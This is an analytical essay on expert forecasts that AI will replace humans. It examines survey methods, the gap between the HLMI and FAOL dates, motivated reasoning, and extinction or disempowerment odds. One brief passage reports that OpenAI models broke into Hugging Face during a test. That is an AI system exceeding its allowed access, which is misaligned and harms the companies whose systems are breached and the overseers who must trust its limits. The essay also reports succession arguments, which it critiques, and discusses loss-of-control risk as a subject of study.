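# Expert forecasts that AI will replace humans: how accurate they are and how far they reflect wishes

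## What do experts mean when they say AI will replace humans?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people otherwise do by thinking. Some of the people who know the field best predict that such machines will replace humans. The predictions come from researchers who answer surveys, from executives of AI companies, from economists, and from practised forecasters with no special knowledge of AI. A listener has two obvious reasons for doubt. Experts have a mixed record as forecasters, and some of these experts seem to want what they predict. To check either suspicion, one first has to know what a given expert is predicting, and the phrase "AI will replace humans" can carry at least five different claims:

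- Machines will be able to do everything that human workers do, whether or not anyone employs them for it.
- Machines will actually take the jobs.
- Humans will lose control of events, though they may live on.
- Humans will die out.
- Humans will hand their place to machines willingly, as parents leave a house to their children.

"Displacement" can describe all of these if the speaker says which kind. None of them implies the next. Machines that could do every job might go unused because the law forbids them or customers dislike them. People without jobs might still vote, own property and switch the machines off. Extinction may not require a machine that can do every job. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, includes machine-designed viruses among the possible causes, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill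 Humans* (2026).

The labels in use make things worse. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort experts into camps and give the name "replacement doctrine" to the mildest view, on which AI takes over much human work while states, markets and the species carry on. A believer in replacement, in that vocabulary, is someone who does not expect humans to disappear. Their "extinction doctrine" also takes in futures in which people survive under permanent subjugation. They defend the name on the ground that extinction is the outcome this camp predicts most often. (The authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, and at Conjecture, an AI safety company.)

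Even forecasts of the same kind of displacement may not be comparable. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and other researchers then gave their own odds. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent, with no time limit in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures can't be used to rank the three men by how alarmed they are, because the time limits and conditions differ. If Williams thought regulation or a slowdown as likely as not, and believed either would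 remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 35 per cent. Irving might put the risk within a decade below Hubinger's figure, since his own estimate has no stated time limit.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, gave a different kind of warning that month. He sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The article's headline refers to extinction, but his forecast is about losing control.

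### Feasibility, adoption and outcome

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) gives the most careful definitions of the first kind of displacement. The research group AI Impacts has run the survey four times since 2016 among authors at leading AI conferences. Its two definitions look almost the same.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An earlier survey, the basis for this wording, set a lower bar: a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Forecast dates for "HLMI" from two surveys may therefore refer to different machines. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents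 to leave out aspects of a task for which being human is itself an advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member, and added, "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. Grace and colleagues count an occupation as fully automatable if "machines could be built" to do its work better and more cheaply than people do. The exception for juries applies here too, as does the instruction about feasibility, so an occupation can qualify before anyone has built the machines or dismissed the workers.

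An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or close to one, so a world with HLMI should already have FAOL or be near it. Yet researchers expect FAOL decades later. In the latest round, they gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042 and FAOL an even chance by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far apart. The FAOL question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through these examples may have led respondents to give later dates. Another possible reason is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have read FAOL as a question about adoption, despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of this literature,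 makes that mistake when it describes FAOL as an estimate that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which the survey's wording excludes.

Feasibility, adoption and outcome are separate things to forecast, so forecasts of different kinds can differ enormously about the same year without contradicting each other. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from the US government's catalogue of occupations. They estimate that, if recent trends last, leading models will complete most such tasks with 88 to 97 per cent success by 2030. This forecast covers only feasibility, and the ability it describes is well short of HLMI because it excludes physical work and counts "minimally sufficient" quality as success.

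For the same year, a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities asked 69 economists what would happen to work. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that even in one scenario of rapid progress, in which AI does years of research in days, they expected US labour force participation to fall only from 61.9 to 59.3 per cent. Participation includes people who are looking for a job, so it would understate the losses. Still, most of the gap between AI being able to do nearly all work and a 2.6-point fall in participation comes from how fast firms buy the systems and reorganise around them, and what new work people find.

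Confusing these forecasts leads people to treat evidence against one as a refutation of another. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts the chief executive's prediction of a "white-collar bloodbath" with a July 2026 statement by the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. McCrory's remark is evidence about adoption and outcomes so far. It counts against forecasts of large effects by mid-2026, less against forecasts for later years, and hardly at all against forecasts of what machines will be able to do.

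### Forecast, preference and inevitability

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, whereas a preference is a claim that it would be good. A forecast should preferably include a date and a probability, so that events can prove it wrong. What people expect may or may not match what they want. Hinton says a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade is not an unreasonable estimate, and he plainly dreads it. Sam Altman hoped for an outcome he did not expect. In the year he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machines might solve many of humanity's serious problems but that this was not "the default case".

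A claim of inevitability is stronger than a forecast. It adds that no choice open to anyone would prevent the event.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), makes all three kinds of claim about succession, in which AI replaces humanity as its heir. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable, and argued for this in four steps. He said that no government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

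This part of the argument is empirical, so people can dispute it with evidence. A reader who gave each of the four steps a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps held, would give the conclusion about a 66 per cent chance, which makes it likely but far from "inevitable". The last step, from intelligence to power, looks the weakest to an outsider, since the two are only loosely related among people, and machines have owners who can withhold power from them. Sutton could reply from his first step that nobody is in charge of the whole world, so some owner somewhere will grant it. Much of the disagreement about succession is over whether that reply is right. The argument also gives no date, so no particular year can refute it. And Sutton predicts succession to AI *or to augmented humans*, so a world run by people with enhanced brains would prove him right, though many would not call that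 replacement.

He then turns to evaluation, encouraging people to "think positively" about succession. He thinks humanity should be proud of bringing designed minds into the universe, and says that whether to regard them as offspring or as strangers is "our choice". He grants that succession could turn out badly, but says he is open to change partly because he considers the present state of the world pretty bad. None of this follows from the four steps. Patel accepts every step and the conclusion but is still not reassured. He points out that future Nazis would be human too, and that kinship would not make anyone comfortable about handing power to them.

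In the interview Sutton mostly keeps the two parts distinct, but in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he joins them in a single sentence, writing that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". This argument depends on the further premise that people should welcome whatever they cannot prevent, which is hard to believe of ageing or earthquakes. A weaker premise, that there is no point in fighting what cannot be prevented, is more plausible, but it supports resignation rather than the pride Sutton asks for.

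### How a wish could enter a forecast

When someone thinks succession is both good and inevitable, the first belief may have produced the second. Psychologists call this kind of influence motivated reasoning. The standard account, Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and picks the methods of thinking that seem most appropriate. A person with a directional goal wants a particular answer and picks the methods most likely to produce it. Both goals are motives, and a person can have both at once, but "motivated reasoning" now usually means reasoning in which a strong directional goal outweighs the wish to be accurate. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) uses the term in this narrower sense.

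Kunda describes a biased search of memory. Students who want to believe that they will do well recall more of their successes than their failures, then build a theory on what they recalled. They don't notice the bias, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity". People can reach the conclusion they want only if they can make a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and strong contrary evidence often forces them to give it up. Evidence about the 2040s is thin, so forecasters can more easily make a case for what they want to believe. A researcher who longs for thinking machines could remember every test that AI passed ahead of schedule, while one who finds the idea repellent could remember every product that came late, and both would feel that the facts had settled the question.

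Accusing forecasters of motivated reasoning is different from accusing them of dishonesty. Liars say what they do not believe, while marketers choose their words for the effect on buyers, investors or legislators, whether or not they believe them. Motivated reasoners believe their forecasts because a wish has shaped the belief itself. When Coxon resigned, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone and that "This is not a marketing stunt". He also said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. This is the testimony of one departing employee. If he is right, the fear is not only advertising, but it could still be a product of motivated reasoning, since motivated reasoners are sincere.

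Honest error is harder to rule out. A forecaster can be badly wrong without wishing for any outcome, by misreading a question or trusting a trend that later changes. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s reinterpreted every experiment on motivated reasoning this way, arguing that people may have drawn flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. The same alternative explanation applies to AI researchers. People who expect thinking machines soon have a good reason to take up the subject, so a field full of believers may only reflect who chose to join it. Wanting to be right doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In one experiment Kunda cites, people who expected to have to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information.

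### The hopes in question, and the other motives

Critics who say these forecasts reflect wishes have three hopes in mind, including legacy and succession. The legacy motive is the wish to have done something that will matter after one's death, such as helping to build the most important machine in history. The succession motive is the wish for AI to inherit humanity's place, which a person can have without having contributed anything. The Algorithmic Bridge's *God Is Dead So They Are Building a New One* quotes a clear example of the succession motive. In 2012, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, told an audience to think of humanity as a small stepping stone towards greater complexity, and to be content with that.

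The immortality motive can be literal or symbolic. Literal immortality means not dying, either through life extension (medicine that postpones death, perhaps indefinitely) or through mind uploading (copying the workings of a brain into a computer in the hope that the person continues there). Symbolic immortality is the sense of living on through children, works, a nation or, in this case, machines. It overlaps with the other two hopes, since a lasting legacy or an artificial heir can provide it. Altman's 2015 essay, which the same article quotes, moves from literal immortality to an artificial heir within two sentences, suggesting that people might upload themselves and live forever in computers, or that the machine might be a descendant of humanity.

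These hopes would bias a forecast in different ways. Someone who wants to be uploaded needs the technology before they die, so they should tend to predict an early date. Wanting a legacy or wanting AI to succeed humans should have less effect on the date, because the work could prove important at any time and succession would still please those who want it if it took five hundred years. A person who hopes never to die also has a strong motive to underestimate the risk of extinction.

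Directional goals can also come from sources other than hope. Hutmacher and colleagues list material gain, a positive self-image and protection from threats to one's identity, and they note a dispute over whether money biases people by itself or only when their identity is also at stake. Fear can make people exaggerate a danger or avoid thinking about it. Forecasters also have a reputational reason to stick to their earlier predictions, whether those were "soon", "never" or "we will all die". Sceptics are attached to the idea that humans are special. The writer of The Algorithmic Bridge declares himself "team human" and says that he cannot be content with the small role Schmidhuber assigns us. AI researchers may feel something similar about their own work. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable, the largest group of answers fell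 under computing and mathematics. That could reflect vanity or a reasoned view that somebody has to automate all the other jobs first.

Motive and knowledge are often hard to separate because the same people have both. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Anthropic published, found that over half of the company's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, against 5 per cent of US workers. Anthropic's staff work for a company that sells AI, but they also get more out of using it. Among them, 59 per cent say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, against 26 per cent of the US adults who use it at work. Either fact could explain why they expect so much, and the gap in the forecasts does not show which one does.

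## How do experts arrive at a date or a probability?

How people produce a forecast shows where a wish could affect it. Grace and colleagues note in their survey paper that there is no agreed method, and conclude that forecasters have to combine several "noisy methods". People rely on unaided judgement, compare AI with past technologies, extend a measured trend or build an explicit model, and most forecasts mix these approaches.

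### Judgement and comparison

The easiest method is to ask people who know the field, as the ESPAI does. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the survey takes about 15 minutes, and the date of HLMI is only one of many subjects in it. Some respondents will have thought about that date for years, but few can be doing any new analysis. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says that readers should treat the answers as "rough estimates". She argues that asking is still worthwhile because every decision about AI policy already rests on somebody's guess, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding.

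Averaging many guesses helps when some are too high and others too low, because the errors partly cancel. It doesn't remove an error that most respondents share. If AI researchers as a group want their field to succeed, and this biases their answers, surveying more of them only measures the biased opinion more precisely.

A forecaster can instead start from history, by choosing similar past events and checking how long they took or how much change they brought. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of the same name (LEAP), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. For one question of this sort, panelists compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of older inventions. The median expert put it level with electricity or the car, and experts gave a 32 per cent chance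 that it would at least match the printing press or the Industrial Revolution.

Experts who forecast from history have to decide which comparison to use. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, so someone who compares AI to electricity will expect work to change slowly even after capable machines exist. Someone who compares it to other software, which firms can copy and install overnight, will expect work to change quickly. A third person may reject every comparison because no earlier invention could do research on its own successor. All three positions are reasonable, and they lead to very different dates.

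### Extending a trend

Trends look more objective than comparisons because they start from measurements, but the rough trend that Grace and colleagues projected in their survey started from opinions. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they entered it, then projected the same pace forward. A researcher who had worked for five years and thought the area had covered a fifth of the distance would have twenty years to go. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly, and far below the 93 years they gave for FAOL. The projection ignores acceleration, although 60 per cent of respondents thought their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it.

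Even with better measurements, a forecaster has to choose which curve to fit to them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure for the share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100 per cent around the end of 2027. A curve of constant doubling reaches it before the end of 2026, and an S-shaped curve could level off at 40 per cent. Two points can't show which curve is right, and a dozen might not either, because S-shaped growth looks like constant doubling early on.

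The same paper reports some extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028, and rightly calls them tentative. It also notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. A system can therefore perform much worse on a particular kind of work than the average trend suggests, and to replace a research team it would have to do every kind of work the team does.

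### Explicit models

Forecasters who build a model write down their steps, so other people can see and change them. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a model to forecast when there will be an automated coder, an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company. The forecast builds on time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time.

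To turn horizons into a date, a forecaster needs to know the current horizon, how quickly it doubles, and how long it must be for an AI to count as an automated coder. The date depends a lot on the last two. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the horizon is 16 hours in October 2026 and an automated coder needs a horizon of about three working months, or roughly 500 hours. That takes five doublings, which gives a date of mid-2028 at four months per doubling and September 2029 at seven. If the coder needs a full working year, about 2,000 hours, it takes seven doublings, and the same two rates give early 2029 and late 2030.

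Past data can inform the doubling time, but forecasters must still judge whether the pace will last. It could quicken if AI speeds up AI research, or slow down if money or chips run short. The required horizon is almost pure judgement, so people who agree about every test result so far can still disagree about it. A system with a one-year horizon fails at half of year-long tasks, which most employers would not accept from a programmer, but a company could run many copies and keep the attempts that worked.

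In an older example, some of a model's inputs came from people other than its builder. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model uses comparisons with biology, including the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and then estimates when that much will be affordable. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusual accuracy, forecast some of the quantities the model needs. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* puts their numbers into the model and gets a 3 per cent chance that the necessary computation will be attainable by 2030. That figure is not quite anyone's opinion, because the superforecasters did not have to endorse the model and Cotra did not endorse their inputs.

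In recent years surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* takes this as a stronger signal than any one of them would give, because the methods are independent. But they are only partly independent, since survey respondents read about the models, model builders look at the surveys, and everyone saw ChatGPT. The review also says that all the methods have significant limitations and that too few forecasts have resolved to check anyone's calibration.

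### One date from 1,714 answers

The ESPAI's headline dates come from a procedure with several steps, each of which affects the result, although they sound like something a researcher might have said.

Grace and colleagues show each respondent only some of the questions. In the 2023 round these were chosen at random, so 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, while each person got only four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. Critics have mistaken this for people skipping questions, but AI Impacts replies that respondents who saw an ordinary question answered it 96 per cent of the time. Random assignment also allows answers to different wordings to be compared. Because only chance decides who sees which wording, a large difference between the groups' answers has to come from the questions.

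A second random draw assigned each respondent one of two forms for all questions about timing. Half got *fixed probabilities* and said how many years it would be until a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half got *fixed years* and gave the probability that the milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure was 40 years, because an earlier survey used 40 by mistake and the team has kept it for consistency.)

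Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years group reached an even chance of HLMI after 34 years and the fixed-probabilities group after only 17, although both forms of the question cover the same beliefs and should produce the same answer. They do not know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The familiar 2047 date is therefore a compromise between two groups whose answers differ only because the question was framed differently.

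Each respondent has now given three points, each a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to these points to estimate the probability the respondent would have given for any other year. It uses gamma curves, which start at zero in the present and climb towards certainty. Two numbers fix the shape of a gamma curve, so it can pass exactly through two of a respondent's points but will usually miss the third. The team treats an answer of "never" as 100,000,000 years.

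Finally, the team averages all the respondents' probabilities for each calendar year. These averages form a new curve, and the headline date is the year in which that curve reaches 50 per cent.

This differs from finding the typical respondent's date. The table shows the probabilities that three invented respondents give to HLMI by various years.

| | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 | 2075 | 2115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
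| Asha (invented) | 50% | 70% | 85% | 95% | 99% |
| Bruno (invented) | 20% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Carol (invented) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Average of the three | 23% | 40% | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| Median of the three | 20% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 90% |

Asha's forecast reaches 50 per cent in 2035, Bruno's in 2045 and Carol's in 2115. The median date is 2045. Averaging their probability curves, as the ESPAI does, gives a curve that reaches 50 per cent in 2055. Averaging the three dates would give 2065.

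Suppose Asha becomes certain that HLMI will exist by 2045. The averaged curve then reaches 50 per cent in 2045 instead of 2055, while the median date does not move. If instead Asha keeps her original answer and Carol changes hers to "never", the averaged curve still crosses 50 per cent in 2055, but it never reaches 80 per cent, because two probabilities of 100 per cent and one of zero average 67 per cent. The median again does not move. The average of the dates, with Carol's entered as 100,000,000 years, is more than 33 million years away, which is why nobody uses that method here.

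It is reasonable to use the averaged curve if people with extreme views may know something, or the median if one suspects them of carelessness or zeal. Choosing between the two methods requires a judgement about the respondents that can't be made from their answers.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

In the 2023 round, the averaged curve reached 50 per cent in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL, 69 years later. Portfolio gives dates of 2042 and 2098 for the 2024 round, which are still 56 years apart. The gap was also over sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so one unusual sample does not explain it.

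The gap does not come from the curve fitting either, because it also appears in the raw answers reported in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). On the fixed-probabilities form, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance within 20 years and FAOL a 50 per cent chance within 70. On the fixed-years form, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance within 40 years and FAOL a 10 per cent chance within 50.

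If the two questions are about nearly the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording that should make no difference. Grace and colleagues lean towards this explanation but do not commit to it, because people may not think of an occupation as a set of tasks.

Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume undisrupted science, but that can't explain much of the gap between the two forecasts. In the original analysis, the FAOL curve reaches only 20 per cent in 2051, when the HLMI curve has already passed 50. If fear of disruption accounted for the whole gap, respondents would have to see at least a 60 per cent chance of a disruption bad enough to stop automation by 2051. That would be a strange average view, though some people do expect a catastrophe on that scale.

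Respondents may also have confused feasibility with adoption. Or the word "occupation" may have made them think of physical work, such as surgery or driving, while "task" made them think of work at a screen. Grace and colleagues think both explanations are possible, based on their experience testing the questions on people beforehand. If either is right, the two groups were answering different questions, and the HLMI date is too early for what the definition says, the FAOL date is too late, or both.

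The order of the questions looks like a better explanation. Before the FAOL question, that group answered questions about particular jobs and then had to estimate a date for an occupation they had named as one of the last to be automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind, and the date for all occupations can't be earlier than the date for the hardest one. HLMI also covers the hardest task, but those respondents didn't have to name it. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random half of the HLMI group to begin by naming the task they expect to be automated last. If the explanation is right, their dates should move decades later. Even then it would be unclear which date to believe. Thinking about a hard case can correct an oversight, but it can also make people think something is impossible because they can't picture it.

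In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues more bluntly that respondents chose not to think very hard about it. He asks whether they really expect AI that does everything better than people, including AI research, to exist for generations while the world carries on as normal. The two dates are averages over separately drawn groups, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves. Still, he is probably right that many had no settled belief about either date until they were asked.

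### The same answers, analysed again

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 ESPAI answers using different methods. He pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight because he considered them two framings of one question. He used the median instead of the average, and replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three of a respondent's points. He also showed how widely the respondents disagreed, whereas earlier charts had shown only a few randomly chosen individual curves.

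| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His figure of 2110 for FAOL differs slightly from the published 2116.) The same survey can therefore yield 2047, 2073 or 2116 as the year when experts expect machines to outdo people at everything.

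Adamczewski has high confidence in the flexible curves, but they barely affect the total. That is a little surprising, because the gamma curves fit some people's answers badly. One respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent. The switch to the median has a large effect, but he has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He chose the median partly for convenience, because the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as the median of the years.

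Methods of combining probabilities differ in how much weight they give to extreme answers. If two forecasters say 1 and 10 per cent, their simple average is 5.5 per cent. If the first says 0.1 per cent instead, a tenth of the original figure, the average only drops to 5.05 per cent, but the geometric mean of the odds drops from 3.2 to 1.0 per cent. Many statisticians prefer the geometric mean in principle, but it breaks down when people answer 0 or 100 per cent, as many ESPAI respondents did.

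His most disputable choice is to pool HLMI with FAOL, and he has only moderate confidence in it himself. The pooled date, 2073, is a fair summary if the two questions mean the same thing and the answers differ because of wording, but if the questions mean different things, it answers neither. He replies that earlier analyses already pooled the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, so anyone who objects to pooling on principle should object to 2047 too. He also argues that keeping the results separate lets readers pick the one that suits them. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

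Readers soon drew a conclusion from his work that one post puts in its title, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. Its author offers a bet to people who expect AI much sooner than the median expert does. The title is fair to anyone who has heard only the 2047 date. But the pooled dates are earlier than the FAOL dates at every probability level, and the pooled 80 per cent date is slightly earlier than even the HLMI one.

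The disagreement among respondents may matter more than any of these years. In the pooled results, the middle half of experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere between 1 and 60 per cent. For FAOL alone, estimates for the years around 2080 to 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, with few in between, so an average of 50 per cent would describe almost nobody's view. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable", and these results give that description some support.

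### What LEAP's percentages mean

A forecast that looks like a probability may not be one. LEAP's panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops cures for cancer on its own. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance and the slow scenario 28 per cent.

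A critic pointed out that the panelists had not given probabilities. The question asked what percentage of panelists would vote, at the end of 2030, for each scenario as the best match for the world. The institute plans to hold this vote because no official statistic will record whether progress was "rapid". A forecast that a candidate will get 55 per cent of the vote does not mean that she has a 55 per cent chance of winning, and the same is true of the panelists' forecasts for each scenario.

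Suppose one panelist is sure that exactly 23 per cent of voters will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that everybody will choose it and that otherwise nobody will. Both can answer 23 if the second reports an average over the possibilities, but only the second has given the scenario a 23 per cent chance of winning the vote. If the second panelist reports the most likely share instead, the answer is zero. Readers can't tell from the published percentage which view a panelist held. "Best matches" is also a weak test, since the world could be closer to the rapid scenario than to the others even if cancer remained uncured.

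The institute accepted the criticism and reworded the result to say that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, but the old wording had already circulated. Forecasts about vague events are still hard to score, because somebody has to judge whether they happened. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, so the forecast depends partly on Bostrom's judgement. LEAP has since asked more directly about dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a wave from April and May 2026 that included timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario.

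### Where a wish could enter

Wishes can change a forecast without anyone falsifying anything, because forecasters and those who quote them have so many defensible choices. The choice of definition is the easiest to exploit. The same survey gives dates for both HLMI and FAOL, so a person who wants machines to take over soon can quote the first, and a person who doesn't can quote the second. There may be an innocent reason why the six articles gave only the HLMI date, such as its coming first in the paper's abstract. But a writer who never asks why the FAOL date is so different has made a choice without noticing it. In a model like the one for the automated coder, forecasters have the same freedom when they decide how long a horizon is enough, and few readers will think to question that decision.

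Comparisons with the past are even looser. Someone thrilled by the prospect of thinking machines may feel that electricity is obviously too small a comparison, while the printing press may seem too grand to someone who finds the prospect absurd. People feel that a comparison fits before they have an argument for it, and forecasters usually leave no record of the comparisons they considered and dropped.

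A group's forecast also depends on the small probabilities each person gives to very early or very late dates. Asha moved the group's date by ten years by becoming certain, without changing the year in which she gave HLMI an even chance. An enthusiast who rounds 70 per cent up to 100, or a sceptic who rounds 10 down to zero, shifts an averaged curve. The analyst can also change the result, because using the median removes the effect of both. An analyst who chooses the method after seeing the results will know which answer each method gives.

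The hardest choice to observe is when a forecaster stops checking. A forecaster whose model gives a disappointing date will recheck the assumptions and often find a real mistake, but is more likely to publish an expected date with any mistakes uncorrected. Even if every correction is sound, the result will drift towards what the forecaster expected or hoped for. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis before collecting the 2023 answers, which limits this kind of drift in the analysis but not in the answers themselves. Respondents stopped looking for evidence whenever their answer felt right, most of them within a quarter of an hour.

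## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

AI Impacts has run four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which respondents spend about fifteen minutes on their answers. Each time, it contacted every researcher it could reach who had recently published at certain leading venues. It drew on two venues at first and has drawn on six since 2023.

| Fielded | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | Chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
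|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | question not yet in the survey |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | median 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | median 10%, mean 18.3% |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the paper on the 2024 round and confirms the number of respondents. The other figures in the last row come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's (2026) report on the paper. Portfolio also gives the 2022 forecast as 2059, a year earlier than Grace and colleagues do. The announcement describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 respondents it lists for 2023.

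The answers were already 21 months old when the paper came out in September 2026. The respondents gave them before OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article lists that break-in among the events that brought fears of an AI catastrophe into public view in the summer of 2026.

Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18. The expected date barely changed between 2016 and 2022. Most of the change came in the 2023 round, the first since the release of ChatGPT, when the date moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts added four venues in that round, so new respondents may account for some of the jump. A long-standing wish for HLMI does not explain the jump well, because researchers who wanted HLMI in 2023 presumably wanted it in 2022 too. The wish could still have made all four dates too early,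 or made researchers quicker to accept good news about progress than bad.

Opinion about what would happen after HLMI hardly changed. The ESPAI includes a question about the "intelligence explosion" argument, that AI could take over nearly all research and development and so make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that 29 per cent of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports the same percentage, from 299 answers. In both rounds the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. If general enthusiasm had moved the dates, it would probably have raised these numbers too.

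### What the extinction figures mean

The general question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It therefore combines two kinds of displacement, extinction and the loss of human control. AI Impacts chose the broad wording to cover every outcome that amounts to the end of humanity, and it concedes that literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents have in mind. Some respondents wrote in other disasters. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, nearly all the headlines in January 2024 said that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, which leaves out the disempowerment part of the question.

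The median also doesn't show how much the respondents disagree. In 2023 the mean was more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. In Portfolio's figures for 2024, which combine 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reads the quartiles off the survey's chart as 1, 10 and 25 per cent, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That slightly overstates the disagreement, since three quarters of the respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or more, which is higher than most people would accept on a flight. One of his readers similarly argues that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for much the same policy.

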